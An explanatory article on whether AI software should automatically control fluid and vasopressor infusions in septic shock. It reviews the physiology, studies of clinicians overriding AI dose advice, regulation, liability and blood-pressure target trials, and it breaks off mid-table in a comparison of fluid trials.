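# Closed-loop control of fluids and vasopressors in sepsis by AI: why it is deferred and what evidence would justify it

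## Septic shock, its infusions and what closing the loop means

In closed-loop control of fluids and vasopressors, software reads a patient's blood pressure, or another measure of the circulation, and automatically adjusts the intravenous infusion pump in response. Researchers have tested such systems mainly during and after surgery. In sepsis, closed-loop control remains a research technique, and doctors and nurses adjust the doses by hand.

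Sepsis arises when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Pan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sepsis*, cite a modelled estimate of 166 million cases and 21.4 million deaths worldwide in 2021. In septic shock, a particularly dangerous form, blood pressure stays too low without vasopressors, which are drugs that narrow the blood vessels, and blood lactate stays high despite fluids. Lactate is a product of metabolism that often rises when tissues receive too little blood.

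### Why the pressure falls and what the infusions do

Clinicians follow the mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). It depends on how much blood the heart pumps and how strongly the vessels resist the flow:

MAP − central venous pressure = cardiac output × systemic vascular resistance

Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, and cardiac output is the volume the heart pumps each minute. Sepsis can lower both cardiac output and the vessels' resistance to flow. Inflammation widens the vessels, so resistance drops. It also makes their walls leak, so fluid escapes into the tissues and less blood returns to the heart. *Five things the intensivist cannot forget in the management of septic shock* (Pontes, Estenssoro and Machado, 2026) reports that the heart muscle weakens in 40–70% of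 septic patients and usually recovers within seven to ten days. Only a minority of patients need a drug to strengthen it.

This matters for automation because patients with the same blood pressure can need different treatment. Suppose the MAP is 55 mmHg and the central venous pressure is 5 mmHg. The difference of 50 mmHg could come from a heart pumping 8 litres a minute through very dilated vessels, or from a failing heart pumping 4 litres a minute through vessels with twice the resistance.

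Intravenous fluid, usually a balanced salt solution, refills the circulation and stretches the heart, which then pumps more blood with each beat. Beyond a certain point, extra fluid raises the heart's filling pressure but barely increases the amount it pumps. Clinicians call a patient fluid-responsive if cardiac output rises by more than about 10–15% after the heart receives more blood. Only about half of patients with an unstable circulation are fluid-responsive, as De Pascale, Cutuli and colleagues (2026) note in *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle*. Too little fluid leaves the organs short of blood, while excess fluid seeps into the lungs and other tissues and impairs breathing and kidney function. Patients who accumulate more fluid also die more often, but this finding comes from observational studies, in which the sickest patients may simply have received the most fluid.

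Norepinephrine, the first-choice vasopressor, raises resistance by tightening the arteries. It also tightens the veins, pushing stored blood back towards the heart, and modestly strengthens the heartbeat. The drug acts fast. Safer Care Victoria, an Australian government agency, gives an onset of one to two minutes and a half-life of three minutes in a bedside guide last reviewed in 2018. Too low a dose prolongs low blood pressure, while too high a dose can disturb the heart rhythm and starve the fingers, gut or heart muscle of blood. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (Hiroto, Nishikimi and Shime, 2026) describes a study of 250 patients in which 34% developed rhythm disturbances, which were independently predicted by both the peak dose and the length of the infusion. The paper also reports that pressure responds much less to further increases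 once the dose reaches about 0.3 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min). Patients at that dose therefore face a higher risk while benefiting less from each increase.

Vasopressin, commonly the second drug added, narrows blood vessels through a different receptor from norepinephrine. The body makes it naturally, but in septic shock its level is often lower than expected for such low blood pressure. Adding it can reduce the norepinephrine dose. Clinicians normally run it at a fixed 0.03 units per minute because, within the usual range, a higher dose raises blood pressure little further. Too low a dose may not reduce the need for norepinephrine, while doses above 0.04 units per minute can reduce blood flow to the gut and skin.

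The three treatments differ in how easily a clinician can reverse them. Excess norepinephrine wears off within minutes of a dose reduction. A litre of fluid stays in the body until the kidneys, a diuretic or a dialysis machine removes it, so an automatic system's mistake in giving fluid lasts longer than a mistake in giving norepinephrine.

### How doctors and nurses titrate today

Titration means repeatedly adjusting an infusion rate according to the patient's response. In a typical intensive care unit, a doctor orders a MAP target, initially about 65 mmHg for most patients. An arterial line, a thin catheter in an artery, sends a continuous pressure reading to the monitor. The nurse watches the reading and adjusts the pump rate; the Victorian guide suggests steps of 0.5 to 2 micrograms per minute. BACCN's *Safe management of Inotropes and Vasopressors*, a sheet from British critical care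 nurses, warns against stopping the infusion suddenly or letting the syringe run empty, because the pressure would fall fast, and against accidental boluses, which raise it dangerously high.

Not every patient has an arterial line. In the EVERDAC trial, described by De Pascale and colleagues, patients first monitored with an arm cuff had 28-day mortality no worse than those who had an arterial line inserted early, and about 85% of the cuff group never needed one. A loop that depends on an arterial line would therefore require an invasive device in many patients who could otherwise do without it.

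Besides blood pressure, doctors repeat the lactate measurement and look for mottled skin, confusion and falling urine output. They also press on a fingertip and time how long the colour takes to return; more than three seconds suggests poor flow. Lactate needs interpretation because seizures, diabetes and several other conditions also raise it. Catecholamines, the drug family that includes norepinephrine, can raise it too, so the treatment can disturb one of the measurements used to guide it.

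How much freedom nurses have depends on the country. In the Australian and Swedish studies that Nor, de Rosso and colleagues (2026) collected in *Nurse autonomy in the management of vasoactive drugs*, nurses use their own judgement to titrate doses towards the doctor's target. In Brazil, two regional nursing councils reserve dose changes for doctors, but one participant in a Brazilian study described nurses who raised the norepinephrine dose before telling the doctor.

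Manual control of blood pressure is uneven. MacKay, Piper and Docherty (2026), in *Targeting and monitoring mean arterial pressure in critical illness*, recorded the pressure of 66 patients in one Edinburgh unit every minute for up to three days. Fifty-three patients started with a target of 65 mmHg, and doctors changed the target for only ten during the recording. Fifty-five had at least one spell of five minutes or longer below target, but such spells typically took up only 3.3% of the monitored time. *Systolic Arterial Pressure Control Using an Automated Closed-Loop System for Vasopressor Infusion* (2022) reports that patients on vasopressors may spend about half of their treatment time outside a range of 60–80 mmHg. This figure is much higher partly because it also counts pressures that are too high. In Edinburgh, patients who received vasopressors averaged 77.6 mmHg, well above the usual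 target. Neither figure establishes how well manual titration works in septic shock, because only three of the Edinburgh patients had sepsis as their main diagnosis and the 2022 estimate comes from a group that develops a closed-loop controller.

### The parts of a loop and four degrees of authority

Manual titration already forms a loop. A sensor measures blood pressure, the nurse compares it with the target, the pump delivers the new dose, and the patient's response alters the next reading. In engineering, the part that makes the comparison is called the controller. The loop is closed in the technical sense when software is the controller and commands the pump directly, so that a reading changes the infusion rate with no human action at each change. The US FDA's 2023 guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, covers such devices,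 and its examples include systems that adjust fluid or vasopressor rates from measured blood pressure.

Software can have more or less control over the infusion pump. Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026) treat human involvement as a matter of degree in *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*. Four degrees are enough to describe the options for septic shock.

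| Degree of authority | What the software does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends a dose | Decides, then sets the pump |
| Confirmed change | Prepares a pump change | Approves or rejects each change |
| Supervised loop | Changes the pump within limits | Sets the limits, watches, can stop it |
| Unsupervised loop | Changes the pump | Nothing while it runs |

The algorithm can be almost identical in all four, but they differ in how much chance a person has to catch a bad dose before it reaches the patient. Developers can turn an advisory system into an automatic one by connecting it to a sensor and a pump, or by removing the approval step, as Avital, Snider and colleagues (2022) point out in *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems*. According to Felippe and colleagues, however, a confirmation step can bring back the delays and workload that automation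 was supposed to remove, while a more independent loop needs staff who stay alert enough to take over.

### Holding a pressure and choosing a treatment

The table does not show what the software decides. The software could hold a blood pressure that a clinician has chosen, or it could also choose the pressure, the volume of fluid and the drug. An hour of a hypothetical patient's care shows how much these tasks differ.

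A 58-year-old woman with pneumonia, weighing 70 kg, has received about two litres of fluid by two o'clock. Her mean arterial pressure (MAP) is 54 mmHg and her lactate is 4.1 mmol/L, roughly twice the level that raises concern. Because she has had high blood pressure for years, the doctor considers a higher MAP target, but decides on 65 to 70 mmHg for now and orders norepinephrine at 7 µg/min (0.1 µg/kg/min). Five minutes later the MAP is 59 mmHg, and the nurse raises the rate to 9 µg/min. The nurse raises it again to 11 µg/min at 2:12, and by 2:20 the MAP is 67 mmHg.

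At 2.35 it slips to 61. The nurse goes to 13, then 15, and by ten to three the monitor shows 66.

Up to this point a feedback controller could have done the nurse's pump work, probably in smaller and more frequent steps. The pressure is in range, which is the controller's only measure of success. But the nurse has noticed that the dose has more than doubled in under an hour, and she calls the doctor. The patient's knees are mottled, her fingertip takes five seconds to regain its colour, and she has passed hardly any urine. Her lactate is now 4.6. The doctor raises the patient's legs to shift blood towards the heart, which tests her response to fluid and can be reversed by lowering them. Cardiac output rises by only 4%. Ultrasound shows wet lungs and a weakly contracting heart. The doctor withholds further fluid and starts dobutamine, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat.

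She would have treated the same 66 mmHg differently if her other findings had been different. If the leg raise had lifted cardiac output by 20% and the lungs had been dry, she might have given more fluid. If the heart had been pumping strongly and the vessels had been dilated, she might have added vasopressin. When to add vasopressin is also a matter of judgement. Hiroto and colleagues put the guideline threshold at roughly 0.25 to 0.5 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, whereas the intensive care unit in *Vasopressor Dosing Trajectories in Septic Shock According to Initial Antimicrobial Susceptibility* (2026) added vasopressin when more than 0.1 µg/kg/min did not maintain the pressure.

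A loop that controls blood pressure well can hide a patient's deterioration. A rising norepinephrine requirement should prompt doctors to look for a cause, and a nurse who has to keep turning up the pump is unlikely to miss it. A loop makes the same increases without alerting anyone unless its designers add a dose alarm. It could keep the pressure at 66 mmHg while the heart fails, and the steady reading would reassure staff.

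Whether a system controls the pump is separate from how much it decides. A simple controller may run the pump directly but choose only the rate. The AI Clinician, a research program that derived fluid and vasopressor doses from hospital records, makes the far harder choice of treatment, but it can do this purely as advice. Avital and colleagues grade how much a system decides on four levels: manual control, a target that the clinician sets, a target that the system sets, and full automation, in which the system also picks the therapy and decides when to start and stop it. None of the ten fluid systems in their 2022 review went beyond the second level.

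Some experimental systems fall between the two tasks. In *Automated hemodynamic resuscitation system for computer-controlled norepinephrine, vasopressin, and fluid therapy*, Sasaki, Uemura and colleagues (2026) tested one on eight anaesthetised dogs that a bacterial toxin had put into shock. The researchers set targets for pressure and cardiac output, and the software used these to calculate the resistance and blood volume each dog needed. It corrected resistance with norepinephrine and volume with fluid, and added vasopressin when norepinephrine passed 1 µg/kg/min. Median pressure rose from 52 to 72 mmHg over an hour. With a second measurement, software can begin to distinguish the two patients who share a MAP of 55. That measurement was hard to obtain, since the team calibrated its cardiac output monitor against a flow probe around each dog's aorta. The system also added vasopressin at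 a far higher norepinephrine dose than doctors normally would.

The evidence from patients mostly concerns the first task. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) covers the six randomised trials, with 215 patients, found in a search up to June 2025. In a pooled analysis of the trials that measured the share of time spent within a preset pressure range, that share was about 34 percentage points higher with automatic control than with manual titration. Only one of the six trials enrolled patients with septic shock. Its 39 patients were coming off norepinephrine, and it did not contribute to the pooled result.

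As of December 2026, software can hold blood pressure at a chosen target for a few hours in closely watched patients, most of them surgical, but automatic dosing in septic shock is still experimental. It is not yet clear what evidence would justify a supervised loop in septic shock, or whether that evidence could ever support letting software choose the treatment as well as hold the pressure.

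## The difference between advising a dose and changing it

Whether automatic dosing in sepsis should wait depends largely on how well clinicians protect patients by reviewing each dose before it is given. Experiments suggest that intensive care doctors stop most dangerous doses but miss a worrying minority.

### What a clinician adds to each change

A bedside nurse knows things that the software cannot read. Suppose the nurse gives the 58-year-old woman with pneumonia a sedative so that the team can turn her in bed, and her MAP drops to 58 mmHg. The nurse expects the pressure to recover within minutes, so she leaves the norepinephrine alone or raises it only briefly. A controller that reads only the pressure will raise the rate, and the pressure may overshoot once the sedative wears off. Other facts, such as a kinked line, a surgeon's suspicion of bleeding, or a family's decision to limit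 treatment, reach the record late or never.

Having a clinician review the advice also takes time. This delays correct dose changes, but it also allows for a second reading, which may show that the first was false before the dose changes. The delay is more useful for fluid than for norepinephrine, because fluid is harder to reverse.

Finally, when a system only advises, a doctor is responsible for each dose. If she orders norepinephrine at 13 µg/min, her colleagues or a coroner can ask her why. In a supervised loop, the doctor is still responsible for the target and the limits, but nobody chose the particular rate the pump was running at a given moment.

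### What automation adds

The woman's nurse changed the pump four times in just under an hour. In the dog experiment by Sasaki and colleagues, the controller updated the norepinephrine rate every two seconds, or 1,800 times an hour. Small, early corrections can stop blood pressure from drifting far enough to need a large one. This probably explains much of the extra time in the target range that Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues found in trials of automatic control. Nobody could approve 1,800 changes an hour, so a designer who wants corrections at that pace has to let the controller make them without individual approval.

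Choosing a treatment is much slower. The AI Clinician divides a patient's stay into four-hour blocks and suggests one fluid dose and one vasopressor dose for each, so a doctor loses little by spending two minutes considering a suggestion. Speed is therefore a good reason to automate holding a pressure, but not choosing a treatment. Facts missing from the record also matter most in that choice.

### How doctors respond to a suggested dose

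Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, showed sepsis cases on a computer to 86 intensive care doctors and asked them to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour. Each doctor completed 16 cases, the first four as practice. The researchers drew the cases from 24 real patients and showed each doctor different cases under four conditions:

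- the patient's data alone;
- the data plus the spread of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients;
- the data plus the AI Clinician's suggested doses;
- the data plus those doses and an explanation, which listed the five measurements that best matched the patient to the software's category.

Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could measure how much each kind of information changed the dose. With the AI's suggestion, prescriptions differed from the unaided ones by an average of 90 ml an hour for fluid and 0.05 µg/kg/min for the vasopressor. For a 70 kg patient, that vasopressor shift is 3.5 µg/min, larger than any single step a nurse would normally make. Adding the explanation produced almost the same shifts, 85 ml an hour and 0.05 µg/kg/min. Seeing other doctors' doses shifted prescriptions by 70 ml an hour and 0.04 µg/kg/min,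 but these shifts were not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that AI advice influenced doctors more than peer behaviour did, but this finding is tentative because the shifts are similar in size.

Doctors' enthusiasm for AI and their clinical experience did little to predict who would follow the advice. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained advice more closely, so asking clinicians whether an explanation helped them is a poor test of whether it did. Some objected that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. The advice made doctors' doses more uniform when it suggested less than they would have given unaided, and more varied when it suggested more.

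The experiment could measure influence but not benefit, because nobody knows the right dose for these patients. Each case also showed the patient at a single moment, whereas a doctor at the bedside can try a dose and check again ten minutes later.

The same research group then tested deliberately wrong advice in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). They put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients, chose doses and then saw a recommendation on a screen. The researchers had written all the recommendations, but the doctors believed they came from an AI tool. For two of the six patients, the recommended dose was dangerously high or low.

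The doctors were asked whether they would stop a dose if the system were about to give it automatically, which is close to the decision facing someone who supervises a closed loop. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe doses rises to 92% if it includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion.

About one unsafe dose in six would therefore have gone ahead unless a senior colleague intervened. This happened under conditions that favoured the doctors. They had just examined the patient and committed to their own dose, they had no time pressure, and a researcher asked them about every recommendation. A nurse who glances at an automatic pump during a busy night shift has none of these advantages. Eye-tracking, which worked for half of the doctors, showed that they looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but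 did not look more at the explanations or go back to the chart and monitor to find out what was wrong.

Suppose that one recommendation in a hundred is unsafe and that doctors behave as they did in the simulation, where they stopped 29% of safe recommendations. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Not all of those 287 stops would be mistakes, because a doctor may have good reasons to prefer a different safe dose. But a loop that staff interrupt this often would lose much of its advantage in speed and workload.

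Real advice is often wrong in less obvious ways. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) estimated from the records of 6,928 sepsis patients that an AI system's recommendations were better than the original clinicians' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions, with the imperfect advice shown in one of three forms. Physicians who saw a plain recommendation chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time. They would have chosen it 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the recommendation.

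This is the best evidence so far for keeping a doctor between the software and the treatment, because the software would also have scored 31.8% by carrying out its own recommendations. The result applies to hard cases, which the researchers chose deliberately. It also compares physicians' decisions with following every recommendation, so it does not show that physicians did better with the advice than they would have without it.

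The experiment complicates an earlier proposal from the same group. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026), the researchers observed and interviewed six intensive care teams and asked 25 physicians to think aloud as they treated complex sepsis cases. They argued that software should support a doctor's reasoning, for example by pointing out unusual features or showing what colleagues did, because bare recommendations tend to be most accurate in the easy cases, where doctors need them least. But in the later experiment, physicians who received less prescriptive advice chose the optimal treatment only 42.9% of the time. The researchers think a plain recommendation, even a weak one, probably prompted physicians to reconsider their assessment.

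### Automation bias and what it does to the argument

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and disregard evidence against it. It can lead a clinician to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because the software gave no prompt. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

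The doctors in the sepsis simulation resisted bad advice much better. They had settled on a dose before they saw the recommendation, and a plainly dangerous dose is probably easier to reject than a mistaken category on a mammogram. If so, human checking works best against gross errors, many of which a dose limit in the software could also block, and less well against the plausible errors that a fixed limit would let through.

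Even if doctors approve bad advice, removing their approval makes sense only if the software alone does better than the software and doctor together. In the complex cases that Sivaraman and colleagues tested, the software alone did considerably worse. A weak check makes advice more dangerous than it looks, so an advisory system needs much of the testing that an automatic one would need. It also undermines the supervised loop, which relies on people to notice trouble without a prompt.

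Holding blood pressure at a target is different, because designers can make safety depend less on the clinician's vigilance. The clinician sets the target and a maximum dose once, with time to think, and the software applies both every time it changes the dose. Automation bias still matters when someone has to judge whether the heart is failing despite a steady pressure.

### The case for waiting and the case for the loop

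In *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) favour clinician-in-the-loop support over autonomous control on the present evidence. Hospital records show what doctors did and what happened next, but not what would have happened after a different dose, and they omit much of what led the doctor to choose that dose. An algorithm trained on those records may attribute an outcome to the dose when it depended on something the doctor saw but didn't write down. Nguyen and colleagues knew of no prospective randomised trial of an "AI clinician" when their review appeared in May 2026.

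They want software to offer a range of doses, with its reasoning and uncertainty, instead of a single instruction. To counter automation bias, they recommend that doctors assess the patient before seeing the advice, practise in simulations that include deliberately wrong recommendations, and pause when the software and the bedside findings disagree.

Developers of closed-loop controllers emphasise reducing staff workload. Sasaki and colleagues argue that their system would need only supervision during resuscitation, freeing staff from constantly watching the circulation and adjusting pumps so they could focus on breathing support and infection control. This is a reasonable hope, but the experiment in dogs did not measure workload or compare the system with manual dosing. Supervision also takes time, and frequent alarms could use up much of the time the system saves.

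The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Nguyen and colleagues aim most of their criticism at policies learned from records. They see some appeal in controllers with explicit limits on vasopressor dose and total fluid, but consider such controllers unproven too. Sasaki and colleagues let the user set the targets and accept that their system needs much longer tests in more realistic models of septic shock.

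Deferral is therefore easiest to defend where software would choose the treatment, because its mistakes are hard to see, its training data omit relevant facts, and a doctor's review takes little time. The argument is weaker for norepinephrine titrated to a clinician's target, since success is visible within minutes and a wrong dose wears off quickly. Deferring automation of this task also has a drawback, because pressures drift when nurses are busy with other patients. Automatic fluid is harder to justify. The dog system gives fluid based on estimated cardiac output, and its builders acknowledge that an underestimate would lead to too much fluid.

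### When the FDA regulates dosing advice

In the United States, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from medical device regulation. Congress created the exemption in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies it. Software must meet all four conditions to qualify, and a program that reads an arterial line and recommends a norepinephrine dose would have difficulty meeting any of them.

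| Condition for exemption | Software that recommends a norepinephrine dose |
|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements | Fails if it reads a continuous pressure |
| Works from medical information, such as single test results or guidelines | Fails for the same reason |
| Supports a professional's decision without directing treatment | Fails if it gives one specific dose |
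| Lets the professional review the basis of the advice, so as not to rely mainly on it | Fails because the decision is urgent |

Working from the medical record instead of the live signal would do little to exempt software from device rules, because the FDA (2026) counts even hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings as a pattern when software uses them to detect deterioration. The agency says it will not enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other three conditions.

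Urgency is the hardest obstacle to design around. The FDA holds that a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias grows under such pressure. The January 2026 revision removed this consideration from the third condition but kept it under the fourth. At a March town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials explained that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device, and that the classification depends on whether the clinician has enough time to consider the advice.

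In one of the agency's examples, software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and offers several options for intravenous fluid can qualify for the exemption. Similar software that tells a doctor how much fluid to give a patient whose blood pressure is currently falling almost certainly cannot.

Software that controls the pump directly has an even weaker claim to the exemption, which covers recommendations that a professional can review. A closed loop changes the infusion without making a recommendation. The FDA regulates such products as devices and has separate guidance for closed-loop technology. Manufacturers can sell them if they meet the agency's requirements, which for a product this risky would include evidence of safety and effectiveness before sale. In septic shock, putting a doctor between the software and the pump may make the system safer, but the FDA still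 regulates the software.

### A cleared product that stops at an alert

The FDA has cleared AI for sepsis, but with far less authority than a dosing system would need. On April 30, 2026, it cleared a sepsis monitor made by the American company Bayesian Health (Bayesian Health, 2026). The software continuously analyses 115 items from the patient's electronic record and displays a flag reading "Sepsis Risk High". A clinician must combine the flag with other findings and decide what to do. The FDA's (2026) clearance summary states that the product does not control life-supporting devices.

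The company tested the monitor on 7,732 hospital visits, 233 of which involved sepsis. It flagged 185 of those 233 (79.4%) within 24 hours of onset. This missed the study's goal, which required the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 80%. The agency cleared the product on its overall performance, including the accuracy of individual flags. Of 1,895 flags, 221 (11.7%) were correct. Only about 3% of visits involved sepsis, so a high share of false alarms was to be expected.

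An alert can be useful at that level of accuracy because a false one takes up only a clinician's attention. A pump that acted on alerts of similar accuracy would give unnecessary treatment about eight times for every time it was right. The company also cites a 2022 study in which patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on its alerts in time. That study was observational, so patients whose clinicians responded promptly may have differed from the rest in other ways.

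Innolitics' *Software Device To Aid In The Prediction Or Diagnosis Of Sepsis* reproduces the official description of this class of product, which excludes monitoring how patients respond to sepsis treatment. A dosing loop has to monitor that response, so a manufacturer could not simply extend a cleared sepsis alert into a vasopressor controller.

### How European law classifies the same systems

The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a doctor can review. Under its 2017 Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions for individual patients is a device, and its class, from I (lowest risk) to III, depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do. It belongs in class IIb if a bad decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Vasopressor advice in septic shock would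 be hard to place below class IIb, and a regulator could well argue for class III.

The regulation explicitly puts closed-loop systems in class III, as an example of treatment devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient. An independent body must assess products in both classes before sale.

The AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs independent assessment, or a safety component of one. Manufacturers must design high-risk systems so that a person can oversee and stop them, and must help that person stay aware of automation bias. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They may never apply to the simplest controllers, even those that run the pump, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people. A learned dosing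 policy would count as AI.

### Who answers for a bad dose

Classification determines what a manufacturer must prove before sale, but not who is responsible when a patient is harmed. Nguyen and colleagues list unclear liability among the barriers to using AI in sepsis care.

When an AI only advises on a dose, the familiar negligence rules still work fairly well. A court asks whether the doctor acted as a reasonable colleague would have, and a doctor who accepted a bad suggestion cannot defend the decision simply by saying that the AI recommended it. But in the experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, the suggested doses shifted doctors' prescriptions regardless of their attitudes to AI, so the doctor who signs for a dose may have chosen it less independently than the signature implies.

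Under closed-loop control, the doctor is responsible for choosing a suitable patient, target and limits; the hospital for training, staffing and maintenance; and the manufacturer for the software. In the United States, a patient's claim against the manufacturer may also depend on how the device reached the market. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that devices with full premarket approval are protected from many claims under state law. Devices cleared by comparison with an older product generally lack this protection.

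The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes claims against manufacturers easier. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured patient must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

Some cases would still be hard to decide. Suppose a loop holds the woman's pressure at 66 mmHg while her heart fails, and every component works as designed. Her lawyers could blame the manufacturer for omitting a dose alarm, the doctor for setting the maximum dose too high, or the hospital for assigning too many pumps to one nurse.

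## What the infusions should aim for

In a supervised loop, the doctor is responsible for the target, so she needs good grounds for choosing it. Randomised trials give her a reasonable starting number for blood pressure but no comparable number for fluid. In the one large trial where treatment improved on usual care, doctors used blood flow in the skin as their target, which a pump cannot measure.

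### A starting number for blood pressure

The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend an initial MAP target of 65 mmHg over higher targets. Because nobody can hold a patient's MAP at exactly 65 mmHg, the guidelines advise aiming for a range, such as within 5 mmHg of the target. For patients aged 65 or older, they suggest 60–65 mmHg, on weaker evidence. A controller could use either range as its target.

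Much of the case against higher blood-pressure targets began with the SEPSISPAM trial, *High versus low blood-pressure target in patients with septic shock* (2014). The researchers randomly assigned 776 patients to a target of 65–70 or 80–85 mmHg. After 28 days, 34.0% of the low-target group and 36.6% of the high-target group had died, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, developed in 6.7% of patients at the higher target and 2.8% at the lower, according to The Hospitalist. Patients with long-standing high blood pressure needed less dialysis at the higher target, but no fewer of them died. The dialysis finding gave the doctor of the 58-year-old woman with pneumonia a good reason to consider a higher target.

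The 65 Trial tested a lower blood pressure target in 2,600 patients aged 65 or older in British intensive care units, about half of whom had septic shock. Staff aimed for 60–65 mmHg in one group and gave the other usual care, which produced a typical pressure of about 73 mmHg. The low-target group received about a third less vasopressor. By 90 days, 41.0% of that group had died, compared with 43.8% under usual care. Allowing for chance, the true effect could be anywhere from about seven fewer deaths per 100 patients to one more. Patients with long-standing high blood pressure seemed to do especially well at the lower target, with 38.2% dying compared with 44.3% under usual care, which is hard to reconcile with the kidney finding from SEPSISPAM. Such subgroup results are often wrong, and neither is a firm basis for setting a pump.

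The Japanese OPTPRESS trial gave clearer evidence against a high target. Endo, Yamakawa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of targeting high mean arterial pressure for older patients*, compared targets of 80–85 and 65–70 mmHg in 518 patients aged 65 or older with septic shock. They stopped the trial early because an interim analysis suggested harm. By 90 days, 39.3% of the high-target group had died, against 28.6% of the low-target group. Trials that stop early tend to exaggerate effects, so the true difference may be smaller than 11 percentage points. More than half of the patients had a history of high blood pressure, and they did not benefit from the higher target either.

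Pooled analyses of the trials also favour lower targets. In *Blood Pressure Targets for Adults with Vasodilatory Shock* (2025), Angriman, Momenzade and colleagues combined individual records from SEPSISPAM, the 65 Trial and a smaller pilot. They estimated an 87% probability that a lower target reduces deaths, rated the certainty as low, and found no group of patients who did better with a higher target. A later analysis of 3,873 patients added OPTPRESS. ReachMD's *Reevaluating Mean Arterial Pressure Targets in Vasodilatory Shock* (2025) gives its main result as a 10% relative increase in 28-day deaths with higher targets, with a plausible range of 1% to 19%. However, the trials defined "higher" very differently, from usual care at 72–73 mmHg to a target of 85 mmHg, as TheNNT's *Higher Versus Lower Mean Arterial Blood Pressure Targets in Vasodilatory Shock* notes. The pooled result is therefore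 better evidence against routinely high pressures than for any particular target.

Some patients may still need a higher pressure than the average result suggests. *Heterogeneity in the response to a high vs low mean arterial pressure* (2025), a reanalysis of SEPSISPAM, found no sign of such patients in the characteristics recorded at the start of treatment. The researchers did link the higher target to about 2.7 extra deaths per 100 patients among those who needed high doses of norepinephrine to reach it, and to about 1.2 among those whose skin was still mottled after 24 hours. Patients who need high doses are also sicker, and a statistical model can only partly separate the effect of the dose from that of the illness. If the finding holds, a doctor cannot choose the right target from a patient's history on arrival and has to watch how the patient responds. A closed-loop system would have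 data on the dose but not on whether the skin is mottled.

### No agreed number for fluid

The guidelines suggest giving at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours. That is 2.1 litres for a 70 kg patient, about what the woman with pneumonia had received by two o'clock. If her blood flow is still poor after that, the guidelines accept either a liberal or a restrictive approach, depending on the patient and the hospital. They therefore recommend no specific volume for her once her nurse starts adjusting norepinephrine.

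Two large trials compared these approaches before the guidelines came out, and a third has been published since. CLASSIC enrolled patients already in intensive care (Meyhoff, Hjortrup and colleagues, 2022, *Restriction of Intravenous Fluid in ICU Patients with Septic Shock*). CLOVERS enrolled patients earlier, within four hours of low blood pressure from sepsis, at 60 American centres, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Mortality similar with restrictive vs. liberal fluid strategies for sepsis with hypotension* (2023). Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) ran ARISE FLUIDS in emergency departments at 51 sites in three countries and published it in June. In CLOVERS and ARISE FLUIDS, the restrictive groups also received vasopressors earlier.

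| Trial | Patients | Fluid, restrictive against liberal or standard | Main outcome, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLASSIC | 1,554 | 1.8 against 3.8 litres in intensive care | Dead at 90 days: 42.3% and 42.1% |
| CLOVERS | 1,563 | About 2.1 litres less over 24 hours | Dead before discharge home by day 90: 14.0% and 14.9% |
| ARISE FLUIDS | 1,000 | 1.1 against 2.2 litres over 24 hours | Median days alive and out of hospital by day 90: 76 and 76 |

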